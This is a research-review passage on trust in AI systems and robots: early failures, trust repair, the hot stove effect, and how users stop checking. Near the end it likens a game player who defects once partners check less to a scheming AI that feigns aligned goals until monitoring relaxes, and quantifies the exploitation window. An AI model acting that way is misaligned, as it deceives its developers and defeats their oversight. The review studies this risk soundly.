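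People's behaviour during a run can show effects that a final rating misses. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable at different times. These drops in reliability affected people's trust, as well as how often and when they switched between modes. An early drop led to different switching behaviour from a drop in the middle or at the end. The operators' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance, so we should not assume that trust tracks a machine's record.

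The number of early errors also differs greatly between the experiments. Freel and colleagues' participants saw one error followed by 13 correct answers, while Nourani and colleagues' experts saw 21 errors in a row followed by 19 correct labels. Even a fair observer would forgive the single error more readily. Results for single errors are fairly similar in the betting game and image classifier experiments, since one confident mistake early in the game had no clear effect on later bets. A lasting loss of trust seems to require several early failures in a row, or perhaps one very serious failure.

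Freel and colleagues cite two earlier robot studies with conflicting results. Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors reduced trust more at the beginning of an interaction than at the end, while Luebbers and colleagues found that a failure at the end of a task damaged trust more than an earlier one. How serious a failure seems depends on the setting, so severity may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because Freel and colleagues found the largest effect for severe errors at the end. Research led by Antino Kim, described in Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, adds to the evidence for primacy. It found that early errors reduced trust in an AI more than later ones did, even if the AI was accurate afterwards.

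People must also notice an error before it can affect their trust. Participants in the betting game saw the right answer every time, and most people can see that a harmless picture is harmless. Novices could not easily tell when an insect label was wrong, and their trust survived 21 wrong labels. Much of what people now ask AI systems to do is similarly hard to check. Someone who asks a chatbot a legal question they do not understand is in the same position as the novices. For such users, the danger in the first weeks is that they will miss the failures altogether.

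An effect on trust may not carry over to reliance. In a student study published by the Berlin University Alliance, participants rated an AI as more trustworthy if its error came early than if it came late. But the researchers found no difference in how much weight the two groups gave its recommendations. They suspected that many participants had not noticed the errors. Freel and colleagues mention an older experiment in which people continued to rely on an automated engine monitor after it had failed catastrophically in a simulation.

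### Participants who cannot leave

In all three experiments in the table, participants saw the AI's next answer whether or not they still trusted it. In the betting game, participants who no longer trusted the AI could bet nothing, but they still had to judge every answer and learned whether it had been right. Entomologists who had given up on the labelling system still had to look at the remaining photographs. Desai and colleagues designed scenarios in 2012 that forced operators to use the robot's autonomous mode, which kept their attention on how it performed.

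Forced exposure is convenient for researchers because every participant sees the same evidence. But an early failure should matter most when people who lose trust can stop using the system and so see no further evidence, and forced exposure prevents this. When participants forgive a bad first answer after 13 good ones, the experiment shows that good performance can repair trust if people see it, but not that people with a choice would stay long enough to see it.

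Laboratory experiments can also exaggerate the effect of early errors. Participants use a system for a few minutes and know only what the researchers show them. A real user might have a colleague who vouches for the system, or read that the developer has fixed the fault. Such sources could make an early failure matter less, although they could also spread news of it.

Research on algorithm aversion comes closer to real use because it gives people an alternative to the algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015 for the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. According to Nourani and colleagues' summary of the finding, people who had seen an algorithm err tended to favour humans over it. This preference can lead people to rely on worse predictions. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues,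 2024) cites a review of 136 comparisons between algorithms and human experts in predictions about health. The algorithms were better in 64, about as good in another 64, and worse in eight.

Ahn and colleagues' own experiments show that seeing an AI's errors does not always make people rely on it less. They asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants then saw an AI's prediction for each couple and could revise their own. Some also learned what the couple had decided, so they could see when the AI had been wrong. On average, this feedback made people follow the AI's advice more closely, while explanations of how the AI reached its predictions had no reliable effect. The researchers had chosen the task because AI does better at it than people, so the feedback gave participants more reason to trust the AI than to doubt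 it.

The AI's overall record raised people's trust, but individual errors lowered it for a while. When people followed the AI's advice and it turned out to be further from the truth than their own first guess, they trusted the AI significantly less on later couples and often moved their predictions away from its advice.

These results may differ from algorithm aversion because of the choices people had. If the only options are to use an algorithm or a human, one bad experience can move a person from full use to none. Ahn and colleagues' participants could move a slider part of the way, and they saw the AI's next prediction however little they had used the last one. The research from Indiana University gives this explanation some support, since people who could adjust how much they depended on an AI's recommendations were more satisfied and more willing to rely on it. Allowing partial reliance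 might therefore keep some disappointed users with a system long enough to see it improve.

A failure can be particularly damaging when it is a system's entire record. Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, tested robots that guided people through a risky navigation task. One failure in the first round led to a significant loss of trust in the second. That failure was all the participants had seen of the robot's guidance. Most people would be unwise to follow a real guide with that record unless they had some other reason to.

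### What restores trust

AI systems regain some trust just by performing well again. The clearest measurements come from *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), in which 38 people played a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a player's call for help. It told half of the players only that it was busy, and told the others that it had to help someone evacuate the building first. It became available again 30 seconds later, and the rest of the game was identical for both groups.

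Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points during the game. Just before the refusal, the average was about 8 in both groups. Afterwards it dropped to 4.26 without an explanation and 4.74 with one. By the end, it had risen to 6.21 without an explanation and 7.89 with one. The robot's later cooperation alone therefore restored about half of the lost trust, and cooperation combined with an explanation restored nearly all of it. The explanation hardly softened the first reaction but helped later, perhaps because players needed time to get over being refused before the reason mattered to them.

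Each group had only 19 people, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on its size. A longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, suggests a smaller benefit. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 points with it. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are so similar that they are little evidence the explanation made a difference. The refusal also seems to have affected some people more than others. Players' attitudes to robots had no clear relationship with their trust before the game, but afterwards those with more negative attitudes trusted the robot less.

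The robot also had an unusually good excuse, because it had refused in order to help someone in danger. Its explanation therefore showed that it had done nothing wrong. An AI system that gives a wrong answer seldom has a comparable defence. The players also needed the robot to put out some of the fires, so they had to keep working with it while their trust recovered.

Apologies have weaker effects on beliefs about competence. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work, one where it delivered bricks and one where it went to count them. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This recovered 44 percent of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38 percent in the counting task. Most of the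 improvement was in ratings of the robot's interaction and communication. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly, which is reasonable because an apology is weak evidence that the next delivery will be correct.

Naderi and colleagues also found differences by age. Younger participants' trust changed more, but only temporarily. People in their mid-twenties showed the most durable recovery, and older participants' trust changed least. The study had only 30 participants, so each age group contained just a handful of people, and these patterns are suggestions for further research.

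The timing of a robot's apology may matter more than whether it apologises at all. *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot made a mistake while guiding people and later offered to lead them to an exit in a simulated emergency. When the robot apologised or promised to do better immediately after the mistake, 40 percent of people followed it, compared with 79 percent when it did so during the emergency, just before they had to decide. Greetings and other neutral remarks did not have this effect. An apology may therefore have little effect on people's next decision if they hear it long beforehand.

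That result shows how trust repair can work against calibration. The apology gave people no new information about whether the robot knew the way out, yet it was associated with a near-doubling of the number who followed the robot. If the robot had still been faulty, the better-timed apology would have led more people the wrong way. Webb and colleagues describe a related finding by Bai and Chen, who compared explanations for why a robot had not followed a person's directions. Blaming outside circumstances restored the most trust, and admitting a failure of integrity restored the least. A company that measured success by how quickly users' trust returned would have a reason to blame circumstances even when they were not the cause.

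An AI may not gain trust by correcting other people's mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their university courses with a simulated human adviser. When the adviser overlooked an invalid choice and an AI caught it, people trusted the adviser less but did not trust the AI any more, although they always received a valid timetable. In a follow-up, 166 people watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan, and their trust in the AI again depended little on whether it had corrected a mistake. Neither AI had a bad record to overcome. If the pattern also holds for an AI that has one, catching other people's errors would be a slow way to regain trust.

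### Repeated failures, and AI agents in place of people

Most experiments on trust repair involve one failure and one response, but a new system in its first weeks may fail again before people have recovered from the last failure. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations with a robot that repeatedly violated people's trust. According to Webb and colleagues, no strategy fully restored trust in the robot's integrity, and none brought trust back to where it had been before the first violation. They add that the next violation may have come too soon. The experiment leaves open whether trust would have returned after a longer period of good behaviour.

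The pattern of failures may matter as well as their number. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied people working with a robot that failed repeatedly. They found that the type and sequence of failures, and whether the robot seemed aware of them, all affected how people saw the robot.

The most direct comparison of clustered and scattered failures used AI agents in place of people. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, four agents had to combine their answers to escape from a room. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle for itself, and any agent that submitted a wrong combination died. Three agents ran on the language model under test, and the fourth was a script that gave wrong answers in chosen games of an eleven-game series and right answers in the rest. Yujiao Chen ran one version of the series with failures in games 1 and 2, and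 another with failures in games 1 and 5.

Agents were much more suspicious of a teammate whose failures were adjacent than of one whose failures were separate. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 percent of their checks at that teammate's puzzle after adjacent failures, compared with 24 percent after separate ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the shares were 53 and 37 percent. Recency cannot explain the difference, because the second separate failure was more recent than the adjacent ones. The total amount of checking hardly changed. Sonnet's agents made 2.13 checks per game after adjacent failures and 2.11 after separate ones, and Opus's made 2.23 and 2.27.

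Chen also tested a single failure in the first game. Over the rest of the series, Opus's agents made 2.1 checks per game after this failure, compared with 1.3 when their teammate never failed. GPT-5.1's agents made 1.2 checks per game, compared with 0.4. Sonnet's agents checked equally often in both cases. The models also differed in how they responded to early and later failures. In the last three games, Opus's agents were more suspicious of a teammate that had failed in games 1 and 2 than of one that had been reliable for three games and then failed twice. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern.

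These results cannot substitute for data on people. The agents carried their experience from one game to the next in a written summary, and Chen suggests that they could easily condense two failures in a row, but not two scattered ones, into a verdict that the teammate was unreliable. Human memory may or may not work similarly. The results also differed between models on whether a bad start is worse than a later lapse, so there is no single pattern to apply to people. Each schedule of failures had only ten runs per model, on simple arithmetic puzzles. Like most of the human participants in these experiments, the agents could not stop working with a teammate that had failed.

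## How people who give up on a system never learn that it is good

Outside the laboratory, people who lose trust in an AI system can usually stop using it, and then they no longer see its results. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, or on a cold one either.

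People who overestimate a system keep using it, see it fail more often than they expected, and lower their opinion. People who underestimate it stop using it, so they see nothing that could raise their opinion. Even if both errors are equally common at the start, only the overestimates shrink, so on average people end up thinking worse of the system than it deserves. This can happen without anyone overreacting to failure. New AI systems are often both risky and novel, and Denrell and March showed that the effect works against both kinds of option in particular. A risky option is more likely to begin with a bad run, and a novel one may do badly until people learn how to use it.

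*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, applies the same reasoning to mistrust between people. Someone who wrongly thinks a stranger is dishonest avoids dealing with them, and so never learns that the stranger is honest.

People who overestimate a system learn this from further use only if they can see the error in the results. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people overestimated how much time AI would save them on simple tasks. Using AI increased the overestimate and made them more likely to choose it again. A likely reason is that they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it. The hot stove effect is therefore clearest for systems whose users soon find out whether an answer was right.

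### Using a system less is enough

The original theory assumed that people avoid an option completely after a bad experience. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that using it less is enough to produce the bias.

Suppose everyone tries an AI system that is right 90 percent of the time. People whose first try succeeds use it nine more times, while people whose first try fails use it only once more. On average, the first group sees 91 percent correct answers and the second sees 45 percent. The average across all users is 86.4 percent, even though everyone has only counted what they saw. It is below 90 percent because people who start with a failure see fewer later results that could offset it.

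In Denrell's example, an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Learners observe two payoffs, then take ten more if the average is positive and one more if it is negative. If the first two payoffs average +1, the learner's final estimate will be +0.17 on average, but if they average −1, it will be −0.67. Over all learners, the final estimate averages −0.14, and 59 percent finish below zero. More variable payoffs increase the bias, and with a standard deviation of 5, the average estimate is −0.71.

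Learners who follow Bayes' rule do better because they allow for the size of their sample. Denrell showed that their beliefs are correct on average if their starting expectations match the range of options they might meet. But most of them still end up too pessimistic. In his simulations, only half of the options were worse than average, but 53 to 58 percent of the learners believed that theirs was. Their average belief is still correct because the optimists have seen more results and so hold stronger opinions. A survey that counts how many users think poorly of a system could therefore find that most do, even if every user reasoned perfectly.

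Denrell also notes that the bias disappears as observations accumulate, so people who use a system less after an early failure, but don't give up on it, slowly regain trust in it.

### An illustrative example

This example, with made-up numbers, shows how much can depend on the first few uses. A user's trust starts three steps above the level at which they quit for good, and it rises one step with each success. The system is right 90 percent of the time.

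If a failure lowers trust by one step, almost nobody quits. The chance that trust ever falls one step below its current level is the failure rate divided by the success rate, or 1/9. Trust has to fall three steps before someone quits, so the chance of ever quitting is (1/9)³, or 0.14 percent.

If a failure costs three steps, let *Q*(*h*) be the chance that someone *h* steps above the threshold ever quits. The next use either raises trust by one step or lowers it by three:

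*Q*(*h*) = 0.9 × *Q*(*h* + 1) + 0.1 × *Q*(*h* − 3)

*Q* is 1 at or below the threshold and approaches 0 far above it. Solving the equation gives *Q*(3) = 17.7 percent. More than half of the people who quit do so after the first use, because 10 percent of all users see a failure on that use and drop straight to the threshold.

| Starting trust (steps above the threshold) | Ever quit if a failure costs one step | Ever quit if a failure costs three steps |
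|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 8.6% |
| 6 | less than 0.001% | 3.6% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% | 0.4% |

When each failure lowers trust by three steps, starting at four steps instead of three halves the share of users who quit, because a user at four steps does not quit if the first use fails. Users who start at three steps and see a success first also reach four steps, and their chance of ever quitting is 8.6 percent, whereas those who see a failure first all quit. After 30 successes, the same failure only lowers trust from 33 steps to 30, and the chance of ever quitting stays below one in a million.

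Developers could try to solve this with advertising that raises expectations before launch, but this could also make each failure damage trust more. Li and Steyvers found that people react more strongly to outcomes that surprise them.

More forgiving users would be less likely to abandon a good system, but they would also be slower to abandon a bad one. Denrell and March describe this trade-off in general terms, saying that slower or less precise learning makes people less likely to drop promising options but more likely to persist with poor ones. In the example, if the system were right only 60 percent of the time, all users would eventually quit if each failure set them back three steps, but only 30 percent would if each failure set them back one.

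The example also sets no upper limit on trust, so a long good record can keep a user from ever quitting. If trust cannot rise above ten steps and each failure lowers it by three, every user eventually hits a bad enough run of failures and quits, and the early record affects only how soon. A user who starts at three steps lasts about 790 uses on average, and one who starts at ten lasts about 950.

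### Whether people disengage after an apparent mistake

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) looked for this reaction in an experiment with 377 people. In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a photograph and estimated the probability that the person in it was over 21. An AI then reported whether the person was more likely than not to be over 21, and participants could revise their estimate.

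The researchers picked out 3,122 rounds in which the AI had probably looked obviously wrong to the participant. In these rounds, the participant was at least 90 percent sure of the answer, the AI disagreed, and the participant hardly changed their estimate. In the next round, participants revised their estimate 10.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent in other cases.

That comparison does not show that apparent mistakes made people ignore the AI. A round qualified only if the participant barely changed their estimate, so the qualifying rounds came disproportionately from people who seldom changed their estimates anyway. These people would also be less likely to revise in the next round, whatever the AI had just told them. When the researchers controlled for differences between participants, the round, and the current estimate and recommendation, the gap shrank from 11.3 percentage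 points to 0.7, which could easily have been chance. On a related measure, people still moved slightly less towards the AI's answer, and this drop was statistically significant. Kovach and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

Even a clear result would have applied only to what participants perceived as mistakes. Nobody told them the right answer, and the AI was more accurate than 98 percent of them were on their own, so it was probably right in some of the rounds where they thought it was wrong. Participants also had to see its advice in every round, a forced exposure common in laboratory studies.

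People can disengage from an AI that has made no mistakes. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it as the series went on. The researchers attribute this decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own judgement. The decline was smaller when the AI withheld its advice on some decisions. The paper also describes a field study of radiologists in three departments. In two of these, radiologists found it so demanding to reconcile the AI's findings with their own that they stopped considering the AI's findings. Effort may not explain the decline in the finance experiment, because participants never learned whether the advice was right,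 and confident people may have mistaken good advice for bad. But if effort is the main cause, making the system more accurate will not bring these users back.

How programmers react when an AI tool fails seems to depend on how much they already use AI. In *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), infrequent users were much more likely to give up quickly, and many of those with low expectations took the failure as confirmation. Frequent users tended to treat similar failures as puzzles, for example by breaking the task into smaller parts. This fits the worked example, in which the same failure drives away a new user but not an established one. Another possible explanation is that patient people are more likely to become frequent users.

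### Users who leave, and users who return

Records of real use bear more directly on the question because users are free to leave. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyzes logs from Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI that finds papers and answers scientific questions. The paper gives the share of users who made more than one query as about 40 percent in one passage and about two-thirds in another. On either figure, at least about a third of users asked one question and stopped. In the worked example, only 17.7 percent of users quit, so a model based on trust alone probably misses much of why people drop a tool.

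The researchers treat a click from Asta's results to a paper as a sign of success, and users who clicked through were more likely to return. The hot stove effect predicts this, but the researchers did not assign good and bad results at random. People with unusual requests, for example, may have been both more likely to get poor results and less likely to need the tool again.

A smaller study suggests that what happens after an error also matters. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed the complete chat histories of 36 American undergraduates. Students tended to use ChatGPT more in the week after it had apologised and corrected itself, and less in the week after they had repeatedly rephrased requests that it misunderstood. The researchers conclude that repairing errors matters more for continued use than avoiding them, but their data don't fully support this. They counted apologies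 per week, and students who send more messages receive more apologies, so the apologies may only reflect heavier use. The histories also end on the day each student donated them, so they cannot show who later gave up.

Some users who leave an AI model later return to it, even when it has not been improved. *State of AI* (2026) examined use of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies. Most groups of new users shrank quickly. But among people who started using DeepSeek's R1 model in April 2025, the share who were active rose again around the third month, and a later group of DeepSeek users showed a similar rise around the second. The study calls this a "boomerang effect" and suggests that these users had tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work. The logs are not enough to confirm that explanation or to tell whether a failure had driven the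 users away.

Whether a study can detect users who leave and come back depends on how it defines retention. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) counts a user as retained in a given week if they are active in that week or any later one within twelve weeks, so someone who leaves in week two and returns in week ten never appears to have left. By this measure, experienced users stayed with a model longer than inexperienced ones at every point. Experience may make users less likely to abandon a model after a failure, but people who find AI useful are also more likely to become experienced.

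Surveys provide little evidence about whether people return to AI systems they have given up on. According to Futurism's *Abandon Ship* (2026), the share of people paying for Microsoft's Copilot who used it as their main chatbot fell from 18.8 to 11.5 percent between July 2025 and January 2026. The figures do not show why, and these customers could easily return because they were still subscribers. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 45 percent of American adults who never use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason. Some may have tried a chatbot and quit, while others may never have used one. In either case, their distrust can last because they see no results that could change it.

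The best evidence on what a better version can do comes from *Learning from AVA* (2026), which followed an AI assistant for policy and development research over five months. At first the assistant could draw on 50 reports, and it declined to answer 40 to 70 percent of questions. After its developers expanded the collection to more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10 percent. This improvement changed how users saw refusals, which they had first taken as a sign that the tool did not suit their work and later took as a sign of caution. But only people using the improved version could notice the change, and some users had turned to other tools when the assistant refused to answer. None of these studies followed people who had quit after a failure to see whether a better version brought them back.

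### How permanent quitting is

In the worked example, quitting is permanent by assumption. In practice, people may reconsider because a new version makes the old failures less relevant, a colleague's good report gives them evidence they didn't have to gather, or an employer requires everyone to use the system. None of these is certain to change their minds. Most of the entomologists in Nourani and colleagues' experiment had to watch the system label 19 photographs correctly and still barely changed their minds.

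Even a small chance of trying again removes the absorbing state. Suppose that someone who has quit retries with probability *r* in each period. One period always passes, after which the person is still away with probability 1 − *r* and faces the same wait again. The average absence *A* therefore satisfies:

*A* = 1 + (1 − *r*)*A*, so *A* = 1/*r*

If the monthly return rate *r* is 10 percent, people who quit stay away for ten months on average, and 28 percent are still away after a year.

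In the worked example with three-step failures and no ceiling, people who return with their original three steps of trust have an 82.3 percent chance of staying for good, and only 3.1 percent of users would quit twice. People who return warily, one step above the threshold, would have a 33.3 percent chance of quitting again, so it would help if they started with a task that the system does well.

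If trust has a ceiling of ten steps, users alternate between using the system and staying away. Suppose they use it once a day and, while away, have a 1-in-100 chance each day of trying it again with three steps of trust. In the long run, they would spend about 89 percent of their time as users. With a 1-in-1,000 chance, the figure would be 44 percent. Neither figure depends on what happened in the first week, as Page's argument from the Ergodic Theorem implies.

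An average retry rate can be misleading, however. If half of the people who quit have a 50 percent chance of retrying each month and the other half have a 1 percent chance, the average rate is 25.5 percent, which suggests an absence of about four months. The true average is 51 months, because the first group stays away for two months on average and the second for 100. Some people can also stay away permanently if the chance of retrying fades as they settle into other tools. If it is 1/4 in the first month, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, half of those who quit never return, although their chance of retrying never reaches zero.

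An organisation can keep the rate of new trials from falling by scheduling one after each major update, whatever its staff think of the system. Each trial needs only a few people and some representative tasks, so it takes much less effort than requiring everyone to use the system again.

### When giving up is sensible

Retrying takes time, so it can be sensible to give up on a system that might be good. Suppose half of all systems are right 90 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent. A good one would save its user 20 hours over the next year, and a bad one would save nothing. It takes a thorough two-hour trial to tell which kind a system is.

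After one failure in casual use, the system has a 17 percent chance of being good. The trial is worth 3.3 hours on average, more than the time it takes. After two failures in a row, the chance falls to 4 percent and the trial is worth less than an hour, so the user should quit. One percent of people who try a good system will see it fail on both of their first two uses. They will quit and never learn that it is good, even though quitting is the right decision given what they know.

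People who quit for this reason stay away only while the calculation stays the same. If a new version has a 30 percent chance of fixing a bad system, the chance that the system is now good rises to 33 percent, and another trial is worth 6.5 hours. A hospital or ministry would need a larger expected benefit to try again, because another trial may require new contracts and training. The same early failures could therefore keep an organisation away for years after an individual user would have tried again.

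### Experts with a reputation to protect

Some people reject an algorithm's advice even though they know it is good. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) attributes this to career concerns. In its model, a worker makes forecasts with help from an algorithm, and the manager can see both forecasts. Skilled workers forecast better than the algorithm and less skilled workers forecast worse, but only the workers know how skilled they are.

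The company would do best if skilled workers used their own judgement and everyone else followed the algorithm, but Weitzner shows that this arrangement cannot last. If only skilled workers ever overrode it, overriding would prove that a worker was skilled, so everyone would want to do it. Less skilled workers therefore sometimes override the algorithm when they should follow it.

In his numerical example, skilled workers are right 62 percent of the time, the algorithm 60 percent, and less skilled workers 55 percent. When less skilled workers disagree with the algorithm, they follow it only 1.5 percent of the time. If half the workers are skilled, forecasts are right 58.5 percent of the time, less often than the algorithm alone. Ideal use of the algorithm would raise this to 61 percent. Because the algorithm barely improves forecasts, the company has little reason to pay for it and may decide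 that the technology does not work.

Weitzner cites some evidence consistent with his model. Patients in one study gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. In another, 90 percent of judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have, although he acknowledges that some may simply have made mistakes.

People may also protect their image when nothing material depends on it. In the experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants had reason to care how relying on AI made them look. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time, yet they followed it 4.5 percentage points less often than other participants did. The answers they kept instead were right only about 25 percent of the time, and their overall accuracy fell by 2.7 points, to 78.2 percent.

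The hot stove effect depends on a mistaken belief, so new evidence can end it. Evidence that an algorithm is accurate has less effect on workers who already know it is better than they are. In Weitzner's model, less skilled workers follow a more accurate algorithm more often, but never all the time. He considers showing the algorithm's forecasts only to the worker, which would stop managers from treating an override as a sign of skill. But he doubts that this is practical, because the people who maintain the algorithm will want to see its output. This approach would also make oversight harder, since managers could no longer tell when workers had overridden the algorithm or whether they had been right to.

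## How people who stop checking never learn that it is bad

People who keep using an AI system but stop checking it still see every result, yet they may learn as little about its quality as people who stopped using it, because an unchecked wrong answer often looks like a right one. If a system does well in its first weeks, checking starts to feel like wasted effort and people do less of it. They then miss more of its errors, and because they notice so few, they trust it more.

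Suppose a system is wrong 5 percent of the time, and reviewers check every output until they have seen 20 correct ones in a row. About 36 percent of them will stop after the first 20 outputs without having seen an error. If their initial trust was 0.9, with the same weight as ten observed uses, it is now 0.97 under the counting rule, slightly above the system's true reliability of 0.95. The mistake grows if they count every unchecked output that causes no obvious trouble as another success. After 980 more outputs, their trust would be 0.999, and they would have missed about 49 errors.

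Some errors become obvious without any checking. When a program crashes, its author learns that the code was wrong, but a program with a security hole may run for years without trouble. People who stop checking stay unaware only of errors that are hard to notice, like the wrong insect labels that novices could not recognise.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes a similar loop in organisations that use language models for policy and strategy. The models' errors are hard to detect in these areas, so people trust the models more than they should, have less incentive to oversee them, and use them more. The argument is conceptual, and Pilditch does not measure the loop. The loop is especially plausible in strategy, because a plan may take years to succeed or fail and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out.

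### What people learn from checked and unchecked answers

Ahana Biswas of the University of Pittsburgh (not the Biswas who led the belief-updating experiments) simulated users who learn about an AI by checking its answers and by using them unchecked, in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026). In each round, a user can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer without checking, or verify it. An answer scores 1 if it is right, 0.5 if partly right and 0 if wrong. Users keep a tally like the one in the counting rule, but with a column for each of these three results, and their trust is the score they expect from the next answer.

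Users who check an answer learn whether it was right and adjust their trust in the system accordingly. If they accept it unchecked, they still adjust their trust, but by less, and they may count a wrong answer as a right one.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI's answers are right 60 percent of the time, partly right 20 percent and wrong 20 percent, for an average score of 0.7. People who never check mistake half of the wrong answers for partly right ones, and half of the partly right ones for right ones, so they expect an average score of 0.8. Further use does not correct them, because they keep making the same mistakes. If a checked answer counts four times as much as an unchecked one in a person's estimate, someone who checks one answer in five will settle at 0.75, and someone who checks one in twenty at 0.78.

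Inflated trust also makes checking seem less worthwhile. In Biswas's model, a check can improve a partly right answer, or it can expose a wrong one, which the user then replaces with their own attempt. The expected gain is:

gain from checking = ½ × *P* × *m* + *W* × *e* × *s* − cost of checking

*P* and *W* are the shares of answers that the user believes to be partly right and wrong. A check recovers a share *m* of what a partly right answer lacks, *e* is the chance of spotting a wrong answer, and *s* is the user's chance of success when working alone. If *m* is 0.5, *e* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.6, the benefit of checking is 0.146 for a user with accurate beliefs, but only 0.098 for one with the inflated beliefs above. If the time and effort of a check amount to 0.12 on the same scale, users with accurate beliefs keep checking, which keeps their beliefs accurate, while users with inflated beliefs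 don't check, so their beliefs stay inflated. Users of the same system can therefore end up in either group, and luck in the first few uses may decide which.

This result holds only if users always pick the option that looks best. Biswas's users pick better-looking options more often, but not always. With the usual setting, and leaving aside the option of working alone, a user with inflated beliefs would still check about 45 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a user with accurate beliefs. These checks would gradually correct the inflated beliefs. In the simulations, users who started with high trust ended up with the same level of trust as users who started with low trust.

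The simulated effect of unchecked use on trust was modest. When the AI was poor, trust ended at 0.497 if users observed its quality by checking, and 0.534 if they did not. When tasks were hard and the AI was poor, how burdensome checking was affected overreliance more than any other factor tested. Biswas designed the model to isolate mechanisms, not to match data. The model also keeps the AI's quality constant, so it doesn't cover a system that gets worse after users have started checking less.

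### Trust as reduced monitoring

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as checking a partner less often. This definition is useful because researchers can measure how much a person or machine trusts a partner by counting checks. In Lee and See's terms, though, trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour such as checking less, so the results are best read as being about verification.

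In the model, two players meet for about 50 rounds, and in each round they can cooperate or defect (exploit the other player). Checking what the other player did lowers a player's payoff. Some players always cooperate or always defect, so they have no need to check. Others play tit-for-tat, checking every round and copying the partner's last move. Trust-based cooperators start the same way, but once they have seen three more cooperative moves than defections, they check only a quarter of the time. If a check then reveals a defection, they return to checking every round for the rest of the game. A fifth type of player exploits them by cooperating until they reach that threshold and then defecting.

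Perret and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy others who are doing better. Tit-for-tat became rarer as checking took more away from players' payoffs. In games with a strong temptation to defect, trust-based cooperation was the most successful strategy when checking reduced payoffs moderately, and constant defection became the most common when it reduced them a lot. Trust-based cooperators also coped better with accidental defections. Tit-for-tat players retaliate after every accidental defection, which can end cooperation, while trust-based cooperators miss those that happen in rounds they do not check. Missing an error can therefore be useful if the partner is basically reliable.

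Checking less often does harm if the other player is untrustworthy. The payoff formulas imply that, in a 50-round game, a player who defects as soon as the threshold for reduced checking is passed gets away with about four rounds of exploitation if the partner then checks 25 percent of the time, and about 21 if the partner checks 4 percent. Perret and colleagues compare this player to a scheming AI, one that appears to share its developers' goals until they stop monitoring it closely.

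*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to AI users and developers. Developers choose between a safe system, which costs them more to make, and an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. Users choose among five strategies. The table gives users' average payoff per round for each strategy over ten rounds, using the paper's standard values and a checking cost of 0.5.

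| User's strategy | Payoff with a safe system | Payoff with an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Always use it, never check | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Check every round, and stop using it if it was unsafe | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| The same, but after three safe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| The same, but after three unsafe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 3.50 | −0.32 |
| Never use it | 0 | 0 |

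With a safe system, the best strategy is never to check. Checking is worthwhile only if enough developers are unsafe, and the threshold depends on the cost of a check. If a check costs 0.1 and more than about 7 percent of developers are unsafe, users who check less after three safe rounds do better than users who never check. If a check costs 0.5, the unsafe share has to exceed 52 percent. Above a cost of 0.72, checking is never worthwhile, even if every system is unsafe.

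Developers act safely only if enough users check. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round. If the penalty is 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but an average of 0.39 from one who checks and leaves after the first round. If everyone at least tries the system, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only while more than about 11 percent of users check. Users who do not check benefit from other users' checking without paying for it.

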